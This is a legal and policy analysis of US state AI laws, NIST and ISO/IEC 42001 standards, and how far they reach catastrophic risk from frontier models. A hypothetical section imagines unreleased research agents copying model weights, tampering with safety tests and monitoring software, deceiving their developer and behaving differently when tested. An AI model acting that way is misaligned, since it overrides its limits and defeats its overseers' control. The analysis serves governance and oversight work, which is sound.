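A company can "discover" something it did on purpose, because one employee may not know what another has done. Suppose an engineer at the recruitment firm, under pressure from a customer who wants younger staff, secretly adds a rule that lowers the scores of people over 50. The firm's internal auditor finds the rule while reviewing a release. To use the defense, the firm would have to show that it substantially complied with a recognised framework. It could offer its records under the NIST AI RMF or its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though the attorney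 general might argue that a management system standard is not a "risk management framework". The firm would not have to show compliance with a framework if it had first found the rule through its age test.

The defense does not mention curing the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found the engineer's rule and left it in place, though a court would probably try to avoid that result. The question may seldom arise, because only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must give a company 60 days' notice before suing. He cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time and confirms in writing what it has done. The defense is therefore worth most for a violation that a company can't cure, which carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

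### Montana: a duty to consider the standards

Montana's Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212 of 2025, mainly restricts the government's power to limit private computing. However, an organisation that uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or in part, must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest version of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. A plan that the organisation prepared under federal requirements also meets this obligation.

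This is a light duty, not a defense. A power company that lets an AI system switch its transmission lines, for example, has to consider NIST's advice to have a way of shutting down a system that misbehaves. But it could choose another precaution and still comply, provided its policy as a whole is reasonable. It may also write the policy after deploying the system. Of the state laws described so far that cite AI standards, Montana's deals with the gravest kind of accident, since a long winter blackout could kill people, yet it requires less of companies than Colorado's 2024 act required of an employer using hiring software.

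### When NIST revises its text

Texas and Montana refer to the latest version of NIST's documents, as Colorado's 2024 act did, so a NIST revision can change the effect of their laws without a legislative vote. The White House has already told NIST to cut references to diversity and misinformation from its framework. The Generative AI Profile, which Texas cites, includes harmful bias and information integrity among its risk areas. If NIST deleted the material on bias, a Texas company could substantially comply with the profile without testing for bias, and could use that compliance as a defense against a discrimination claim.

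A revision can also make the defense harder to get. If NIST added demanding actions to its framework, a company that complied the day before might no longer comply. Ohio's law addresses this problem by giving companies one year to catch up with a revised framework, and Tennessee's gives them two. The Texas act has no such period, and it doesn't specify whether "most recent" means the version in force when the violation happened, when the company found it or when the attorney general sued.

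The Texas act also accepts any other recognised framework, so a company could argue that the 2024 edition of the profile remains one after NIST has replaced it. That argument would weaken as time passed after the revision. The company would also be helped if NIST reissued the profile under a new title, because the act cites the profile by name. A new title is possible now that NIST is changing its vocabulary to "super intelligence".

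Moving references can raise a constitutional problem too, because there are limits on who a legislature can give its lawmaking power to. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for a campaign against the boll weevil, a crop pest. A company challenging the AI act on this ground would have a weaker case, because NIST is a public agency and neither it nor ISO can impose a cost on a Texas company that ignores them.

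### Who may audit AI in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 regulates people who sell certain AI audits. Senate Bill 813 creates an official designation for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk.

Anyone can now set up as an AI auditor in California. From 1 January 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not automatically count. A certifier that only checks the recruitment firm against the standard probably need not register, but it must if it also sells a report on whether the firm's controls satisfy California's rules on automated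 hiring decisions.

To register, an auditor tells the agency about its certifications and services, names the standards it applies (the law gives those of ISO and NIST as examples) and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Registered auditors must use competent staff and follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but they do not take an exam, and the agency is likely to learn of an incompetent auditor only when someone complains. It can then investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.

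The rules on independence are more specific. An auditor may not evaluate a system it helped to build, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Nobody may seek a job with the client while working on the audit. CalMatters reproduces an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the enacted law lets them apply as soon as the audit is finished.

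The report must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose any important evidence that the auditor could not get. It goes to the client, who is not legally required to publish it, so a job applicant may never see an audit of the software that rejected her application.

Senate Bill 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its methods for assessing risk and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In August, legislators removed a provision for a state commission that would write AI safety standards, though some press reports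 describe the commission as part of the law.

| | Registered AI auditor (AB 1405) | Independent verification organization (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the status | Anyone selling or conducting covered audits from 2029 | Nobody; auditors may apply |
| Test of expertise before entry | None | Under criteria the agency must write by 2028 |
| Payment by the audited company | Reasonable compensation | Market rates, never dependent on the result |
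| Regular reports to the state | None, but must update its registration | Yearly, on its standards, methods, funding and governance |

A verifier can still depend on a developer even if the law bans payment for a good result. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR might have reached the same findings if it had paid for the computing itself. But if thorough testing costs that much, few verifiers can do it without the developer's help, and the agency will have to decide how much help is compatible with independence.

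Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a company to buy an audit. SB 813 expressly says it doesn't, and AB 1405 regulates auditors, not their clients. Other laws can require audits, and California's legislature also passed a bill that would require them for chatbots that act as children's companions. Illinois already requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, as Fox-Sowell (2026) notes in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

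Virginia arguably enacted a law like California's SB 813 first, although Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it the first of its kind in the nation (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Virginia's governor approved House Bill 797, on a framework for independent verification organizations, on 8 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The state senate passed it without opposition.

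### What an audit is worth in a California lawsuit

Earlier versions of McNerney's bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered companies far more protection. In one, private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have been an affirmative defense when a model injured someone or damaged property. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final law includes neither protection.

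The first of those versions would have put great trust in the certifiers. A certified developer could have escaped liability even if the injured person proved that the developer had been careless. To win designation, a certifier would have had to submit a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, *SB 813*, notes that the attorney general could not have modified these plans and that certifiers would have audited their own independence from industry.

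Under the enacted law, when someone sues over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose an applicant in Fresno sues the recruitment firm in 2029, and the firm produces such an audit. The court has to weigh it with the other evidence. The applicant's lawyer might reply that the auditor examined an older release, or might use the audit against the firm if the report listed a deficiency that the firm ignored.

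The clause doesn't require that the company passed the audit or that an independent verification organization carried it out. It probably changes little, because either side in a negligence case could already offer an audit as evidence of how careful the company was. The company does gain a ready answer if the applicant's lawyer objects that the audit is irrelevant.

### The software industry's objection and the developers' support

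The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 in a letter to McNerney on 25 August. Its best point was that the bill gave "identified" standards a role in lawsuits without specifying who identifies them or how. The final text has the same gap. It directs the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when writing the criteria for verifiers, and has working groups help identify standards, but it does not require an official list. A company could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 counts because the agency considered it, and its opponent could answer that considering a standard is not the same as identifying it for use in court.

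The alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, since a company without one might have to explain its absence to a jury. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not establish negligence by itself. The chapter as enacted only partly meets this request. It creates no liability "solely" for failing to follow a standard, so the applicant's lawyer can still mention a missing audit alongside other evidence.

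The alliance also considered the law premature. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside checks, and should rely on international standards and existing accreditation instead of creating its own scheme. It criticised the law for setting no minimum experience for verifiers. As an alternative, it recommended impact assessments and risk management programs, such as those under the NIST AI RMF. But companies usually carry these out themselves, so they can't replace an outside check.

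Sen. Jerry McNerney answers that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks of AI, and that his framework is voluntary and flexible. Legislators approved his bill 37 to 0 in the Senate and 53 to 4 in the Assembly, according to his office's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, although it belongs to the Business Software Alliance. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. He argues that until Congress acts, California can help set the rules for a national system. He adds that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the California bills it now supports,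 but reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Anthropic also endorsed both bills, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which cites Politico. The company has asked for much stricter rules elsewhere. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and for the power to block their release. The two developers' support for the bills is therefore poor evidence that voluntary audits are enough. They also gave up little by supporting the bills, since neither law requires them to hire an auditor.

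The committee's case for audits cites past successes, in part. ProPublica journalists found racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, and Twitter users noticed that an image-cropping tool favoured white faces. They had no contract with the companies involved, and they published their findings. The auditors on California's registry will mostly work for the companies they audit and report to them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares these auditors to financial accounting firms. But companies listed on American stock exchanges must have their accounts audited, and their auditors apply detailed accounting rules. California has no general requirement that AI companies be audited, and it has not yet decided which standards AI auditors should use.

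## Whether the standards and certificates reach catastrophic risk

A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follow the NIST AI RMF without checking whether its AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. NIST gives advice on catastrophic risk, some of it quite specific, but neither NIST nor ISO sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

The recruitment firm has little to worry about here, since the worst its software is likely to do is shut thousands of people out of jobs. For the developer of a frontier model, a standard aimed at catastrophe could contain five things:

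- a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which extra precautions begin, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus
- a required test for that ability
- a required safeguard, such as a filter that blocks certain answers
- a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
- a duty to stop

### What NIST advises when catastrophic risks are present

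In a discussion of how to set priorities, NIST recommends that when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and the presence of catastrophic risks.

The advice covers development as well as deployment, so it would apply to a model still in training. However, the framework doesn't define a catastrophic risk or explain when one is "present". A cautious developer might decide that any model with expert knowledge of viruses presents such a risk, while a less cautious one might wait for proof that a novice had used the model to make something dangerous. Each developer would also judge for itself when it had managed the risk well enough to resume work.

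NIST measures risk by combining the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. Many companies do this by rating each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two numbers. A developer might rate a biological attack that uses its model at 1 for likelihood and 5 for harm, for a score of 5. A chatbot that often misstates a shop's opening hours might also score 5, with 5 for likelihood and 1 for harm. If senior managers see only scores of 10 or more, they will hear about neither risk. Yet even a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year.

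NIST does not prescribe this scoring method, and it advises giving the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death. A sensible company would send every risk in the worst category to senior managers, however unlikely it seemed, but the framework does not require it.

NIST also cautions that a risk is not low just because it cannot be measured. If a developer's tests for dangerous abilities are crude, passing them is weak evidence of safety. NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate. Frontier developers are arguably in that position, because there is no agreement on an acceptable chance of a mass-casualty attack.

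The White House's instructions for revising the framework, as NIST describes them, do not mention catastrophic risk, so the advice to stop may well remain in the revised version.

### The Generative AI Profile on weapons

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, lists twelve risks. The first covers information and abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST is concerned that a language model could analyse and combine public knowledge for someone without scientific training. It also warns that specialised biological and chemical design tools might help an attacker design a new harmful agent.

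NIST played down the immediate danger that language models would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It cited research in which the models gave would-be attackers "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine, and noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment. NIST was judging the models available by mid-2024. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons.

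The actions that NIST suggests for this risk include:

- writing a test plan before developing a highly capable model, to check it periodically for dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks, along with a policy for responding to the results
- setting minimum thresholds and reviewing them when deciding whether to release the model
- having both internal and external evaluators assess the model's capabilities and safeguards, before release and afterwards
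- involving national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks
- checking the training data for information about weapons
- testing how the system handles requests for help with weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards
- planning how to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable
- protecting employees who report a well-founded danger to public safety

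A developer that did all this would have much of what a good frontier safety framework contains. But NIST lets the developer choose the numbers. One developer might release a model only if it refuses at least 99% of 1,000 test requests for help with pathogens, while another might accept 90%. Both would have set a minimum threshold, but the second would tolerate up to 100 dangerous answers and the first only 10.

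Loss of control is not one of the twelve risks in NIST's profile. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The nearest entries cover people trusting AI systems too much or becoming emotionally attached to them, and cyberattacks, including attacks on the AI system itself. A developer could work through all twelve risks without testing whether its model would try to escape human oversight. NIST said it might add risks in later versions, and the evidence it was waiting for may now exist, but the July 2024 version is still the current one.

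### ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of NIST's advice to stop or its list of actions on weapons. Dhiman finds that the standard deals with general-purpose models only through its general controls. The developer must test its systems but decides what to test for.

The standard requires an assessment of a system's effects on society, including those of foreseeable misuse, which gives an auditor some grounds to object. Many frontier developers publish documents about the danger that their models could help terrorists make weapons. If such a developer submitted an impact assessment that covered bias and privacy but left out this danger, the auditor could reasonably call it incomplete. The developer could then add a page rating the risk as low. To object again, the auditor would need evidence or expertise to show that the rating was unreasonable.

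Two companion standards to ISO/IEC 42001 give more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management approach to AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out an impact assessment. Both are guidance, so a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have to follow them even if they covered catastrophic risk.

| | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
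| Capability threshold | None | Suggests that the organisation set its own thresholds | None; the organisation sets its own risk criteria |
| Test for dangerous abilities | General advice on safety testing | Suggested for weapons and cyberattacks | Testing required, but not for any named danger |
| Safeguard against misuse | None specified | Suggests checking how the system handles dangerous requests | None specified; the organisation chooses its controls |
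| Security level for weights | None | Suggests assessing the threat of theft | None |
| Stopping | Advised when catastrophic risks are present | Suggests having a plan to halt | Only if the organisation's own rules require it |

### Which frontier developers hold certificates

A certificate covers only what its scope statement includes. For example, ServiceNow, a business software company that does not compete at the frontier, publishes a scope statement that limits its certificate to the management system "supporting ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools that use its own models and other companies' models. The statement describes the company as an "AI producer and AI provider" and refers to a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025.

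From this, a customer can tell that the certificate concerns AI features in ServiceNow's products and which version of the list of controls to ask for. The roles also matter, because an auditor could certify a frontier developer as a producer and provider without examining how its own staff use its models. A producer develops AI and a provider supplies it to others, while a company that uses AI in its own work has a different role.

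In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had received an accredited certificate from Schellman, an audit firm. The announcement describes policies, testing, transparency and oversight for "our AI systems" but does not give the certificate's scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an online register, doesn't give it either. Anthropic also lists the standard among its credentials in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work. None of these descriptions states whether the certificate covers training, internal deployment or unreleased models. The first place to check is the certificate itself, which Anthropic says is available on its Trust Center.

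Under the heading "Our accreditations", OpenAI says it has an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its "consumer and business AI products and models", and it lists producing AI among the roles that the system covers. That scope is broad enough to include training, but it is unclear whether "models" includes unreleased ones or only those that OpenAI sells to consumers and businesses.

This wording also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI holds a certificate. The same page mentions "certifications" for two information security and privacy standards, but for ISO/IEC 42001 only a management system, which a company can run without an outside audit. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated in July, shows which products each audit covers and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO certifications but not this one. OpenAI may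 well have a certificate that these pages omit, but a customer should ask to see it.

Microsoft says its certification covers the "development, deployment, and operation" of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and it makes the scope statements available on its Service Trust Portal. Microsoft built these office assistants partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A certificate for Copilot can cover how Microsoft selects and tests those models without covering how OpenAI and Anthropic trained them.

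Amazon's cloud business announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Google lists the standard for its cloud services and for Gemini in its office software. These descriptions cover products that customers buy. It is unclear from them whether the auditors examined how the companies train new models or use them internally.

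All five companies claim some connection with ISO/IEC 42001, but their public descriptions do not show that an auditor has examined the most dangerous stage of their work, before a new model is released. At that stage, the model is often more capable than anything the developer sells, and its safeguards may be unfinished.

### An unreleased model as a research agent

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and plans to start selling it in June. In the meantime its engineers run several hundred copies as research agents, which write code, design experiments and start training runs. To save time, the engineers give them access to most of the company's systems, including the model's weights and the software that monitors the agents.

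Before June, an agent might copy the weights to an outside server or tamper with the safety tests for the next model, or a dishonest employee might use a version without safeguards to plan an attack.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer first decides whether the scope of its management system includes the research agents. If the scope covers only products for customers, the auditors have no reason to examine the agents, and the developer can keep its certificate whatever the agents do.

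If the developer includes the agents, it must assess their risks and reassess them when it makes a significant change, such as giving them access to the weights. An engineer who grants that access without telling anyone would probably cause a nonconformity.

But the developer sets its own limit, as the recruitment firm did for its age test. It might stage 200 acts of sabotage and find that its monitoring software catches 190 of them, or 95%. If the developer set the minimum at 90%, the agents can keep working, and the standard doesn't require the developer to keep them away from the weights.

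The 95% figure could also be misleading. NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from those in real use, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently when it is not being tested. An auditor can check that the developer ran the test, but may not have the expertise to judge its quality.

Adding the NIST framework might not help at first. NIST suggests that systems designed to interact only with other computer systems, and trained on non-sensitive data, may need less urgent attention. That makes sense for software that processes temperature readings, but the research agents, which also rarely deal with the public, could do far more damage. Their training data probably include personal information from the web, which should rule out the lower priority. NIST also says that even systems with no human users need regular assessment.

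**The AI Act and EN 18286.** Two exclusions in Article 2 of the AI Act might cover the research agents. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It probably does not apply here, because the developer built the model to sell. One of the Act's recitals confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when used for research.

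Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model from the Act before a company puts it on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not apply to the developer's training run or its laboratory tests for dangerous abilities.

The agents' daily work is harder to classify. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by using it in the EU for its own purposes, if that is the system's intended purpose. An authority could argue that the developer did this when it gave the agents regular work. The developer could reply that the agents are still being tested, or that their work is part of developing the next model, which is not yet on the market.

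This dispute hardly matters for EN 18286, because the standard supports Article 17, which applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems. Writing code and running experiments are not on the list of high-risk uses. If the developer also had the agents evaluate its engineers' performance, that use would be on the list, and the developer would need a quality management system for it from December 2027. The agents' ability to copy the weights of a frontier model would not by itself create that requirement.

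The developer could follow EN 18286 voluntarily, but the standard is based on the Act's high-risk rules, which contain no requirements for research agents of this kind. The monitoring the standard requires would also start only when the model goes on the market in June.

**The Texas defense.** If an agent copies a developer's model weights to an outside server and criminals use them to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer has probably not violated the Texas act if it was careless but did not intend this. It would then not need the act's defense, though the hospital might sue for negligence.

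If an engineer deliberately retrained the agents to encourage people to commit cyberattacks, and an internal review uncovered this, the developer could try to use the defense by showing that it substantially complied with the Generative AI Profile. The attorney general might ask why the developer had skipped the suggested tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and the developer could answer that NIST lets organisations choose the actions that apply to them. This argument would take place after the harm, and the defense does not require the developer to limit what the agents can do.

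Dangerous work could therefore continue under all three. California's SB 53, a law written for frontier models, deals more directly with their internal use.

### Writing catastrophic risk into a management system

Supporters of management systems can fairly reply that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves room for much stricter rules. Since the organisation sets its own criteria, a frontier developer can write catastrophic risk into them. The developer in the example might adopt these rules for its research agents:

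- If an agent completes more than 20% of a set of simulated weight thefts, the developer treats it as dangerous.
- Engineers run this test before any internal use and again after every major update.
- No agent may change the software that monitors it.
- No agent's account can read the complete weights.
- If the monitoring fails, all the agents stop until a named executive approves a restart.

These rules supply all five things missing from the standards. Once they are part of the management system, an internal auditor has to check whether the engineers follow them. The outside auditors can ask for a particular update's test result, interview the executive and look at the agents' permissions. If the auditors find that the agents could read the weights for three weeks in March, the developer has to correct the failure or risk losing its certificate.

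That would be an improvement on a frontier safety framework that a developer publishes and checks for itself. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company keeps such promises, but an auditor with access to its records can, even without knowing whether 20% is the right limit.

In announcing its certification, Anthropic said it built on earlier safety work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. Anthropic goes further in a list of its voluntary commitments, saying that accredited certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". An auditor could provide such validation if the audited management system included the policy's tests and thresholds. Anthropic did not say in the announcement that it included them, or that Schellman checked any test for dangerous abilities. Without that information, the certificate is evidence that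 Anthropic has a working management system, but only weak evidence that an outsider has checked its precautions against catastrophe.

The developer can also weaken its rules. Suppose that in April an agent completes 26% of the simulated thefts, and the executive raises the limit to 30% so that work can continue. Unless the new limit conflicts with the law or the developer's own policy, the auditors can do little more than check that the right person approved the change and recorded a reason. If the reason is plausible, the developer can probably keep using its agents and stay certified.

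Auditors would need unusual skills to challenge that explanation. Judging a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons takes a biologist who knows which steps are hard, and some of the details may be secret. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have people who are competent in AI management systems, which is a different expertise. A certifier could hire specialists, but it would have to persuade its client to pay for them and let them see the model.

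To find out how strict a developer's rules are, a customer or regulator would have to ask for the scope statement, the risk criteria for the worst outcomes and the latest test results. Developers may have good reasons to keep some of these confidential, such as to avoid showing a thief where their security is weak, but they could still let a regulator read them.

### Guidance for extending the standards

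Researchers began working on ways to cover catastrophic risk before NIST had finished the first version of its framework. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) made recommendations to NIST and to users of the framework. It recommended that organisations look for unintended uses and misuses, include in their risk and impact assessments factors that could lead to a catastrophe, and report those factors to others. The developer in the example would then have to consider what its research agents could do with the weights, even though it never intended them to do anything with the weights.

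Barrett and colleagues revised the paper in February 2023, a month after NIST released version 1.0. That version included the advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present, but not a detailed method for finding them.

Barrett, Newman and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed this with a full profile for general-purpose models in November 2023. It is organised around NIST's functions, so a company that already uses the framework can add to its existing records. For example, where NIST asks organisations to document their risk tolerance, the profile advises setting thresholds that would prevent unacceptable risks. It also recommends adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model do harm, and checking the results before each decision to continue.

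The profile gives a willing developer a good starting point for rules like the five above. But it has no more legal force than NIST's own documents, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor cannot require a developer to use it. If a developer adopted the profile as part of its management system, the auditor would have something more specific to check.

Standards for AI agents need further work. Dhiman argues that general-purpose systems and agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence, are developing faster than the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, which only partially address them. This is one practitioner's view, but the research-agent example supports it. Dhiman also notes that people outside NIST have proposed a profile for autonomous systems that use tools. Such a profile could directly address an agent's permissions, which the older documents treat mostly as general computer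 security.

NIST has also drafted guidance for developers of powerful general-purpose models. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST that worked on the risks of advanced AI, produced the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft focuses on deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and includes advice on preventing model theft. It would be more useful against the dishonest employee in the example than against an AI agent that tampers with safety tests on its own.

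The draft is also voluntary. NIST accepted comments on it until 15 March 2025, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It does not appear to have published a final version since.

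## The laws written for frontier models, and the part standards play in them

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all adopted rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. They based those rules on the frontier safety frameworks that leading AI developers had been voluntarily writing for themselves, not on ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF. The rules mention ISO and NIST mostly as sources that a developer should take into account when it writes its framework.

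### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In each framework, the developer promised to apply stronger safeguards before going further if tests showed that a model had reached a certain dangerous ability.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies turned this practice into a joint pledge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories to the pledge, which nobody could enforce. The companies promised to publish frameworks and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

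California's legislature tried to go further the same year with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced Senate Bill 53 in 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

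CSIS compared nine state bills, international agreements and company proposals, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. It concluded that the strictest state bills had failed, while milder ones that followed industry practice became law. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York no longer include shutdown requirements.

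A law that copies what leading companies already do will not change those companies much at first. But it makes those practices harder for them to drop, and it also applies to competitors that never wrote a framework.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* describes as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

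The revenue test can exempt the developer of a very capable model from publishing a safety framework. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, trains such a model and uses it only for its own research. It has no sales, so it does not count as a large developer, though it must still report certain incidents.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

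- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

These figures determine which disasters count but don't limit how likely such a disaster may be. One developer might refuse to release a model with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while another might accept 1 in 100. SB 53 requires both to explain how they set their thresholds, but it doesn't require the second developer to adopt the stricter one.

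A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

This covers the unreleased model working as several hundred research agents, which the developer could leave out of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the developer is large enough, its framework must explain how it manages the risk that those agents will copy the model's weights or tamper with the developer's monitoring software. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

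The developer still writes its own rules. Its framework might let the agents keep working as long as monitoring software catches 90% of staged sabotage. The attorney general could sue if the developer broke its own rule or misled the public about following it, but not merely because 90% was too low. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Vague wording makes such cases harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A company that writes its own obligations can, deliberately or not, leave them open to more than one reading.

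A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists these reports among the law's four main requirements, along with the published framework, the risk assessments sent to the state and the reporting of critical safety incidents.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a research agent copied the weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially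 higher risk of catastrophe. A report of stolen weights will be much less useful after someone has been injured.

### What SB 53 asks about standards

The framework must also describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the official summary on CalMatters. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF, or specify how much of any standard a developer must adopt.

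A developer could meet this duty with very different statements:

- "We considered the NIST AI RMF when designing our governance process."
- "Our ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers our consumer products."
- "Our ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers all internal use of frontier models, and an accredited certifier audits it every year."

An outsider can learn little from the first statement. The second is more specific but leaves out the research agents. The third would give the standard legal force, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer later removed the agents from the certificate's scope without changing the framework, it would break the law as well as its own policy.

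SB 53 lets each developer decide whether a voluntary standard binds it. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend the less demanding commitment, since a company gains no presumption or defense by promising more.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025. It praised the law for preserving developers' flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to get the certificate, and requires the company to keep it only if its framework commits it to do so.

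Developers tend to borrow from safety documents that are closer to their own work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical frontier developer, draws mainly on the safety chapter of an EU code of practice, and also on elements that existing company policies share. These sources are sensible because a developer deciding how to test whether a model can help with a virus will find more to use in another developer's tests than in a general management standard.

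### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that, though vague, was about results. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, and the amended act no longer contains the ban.

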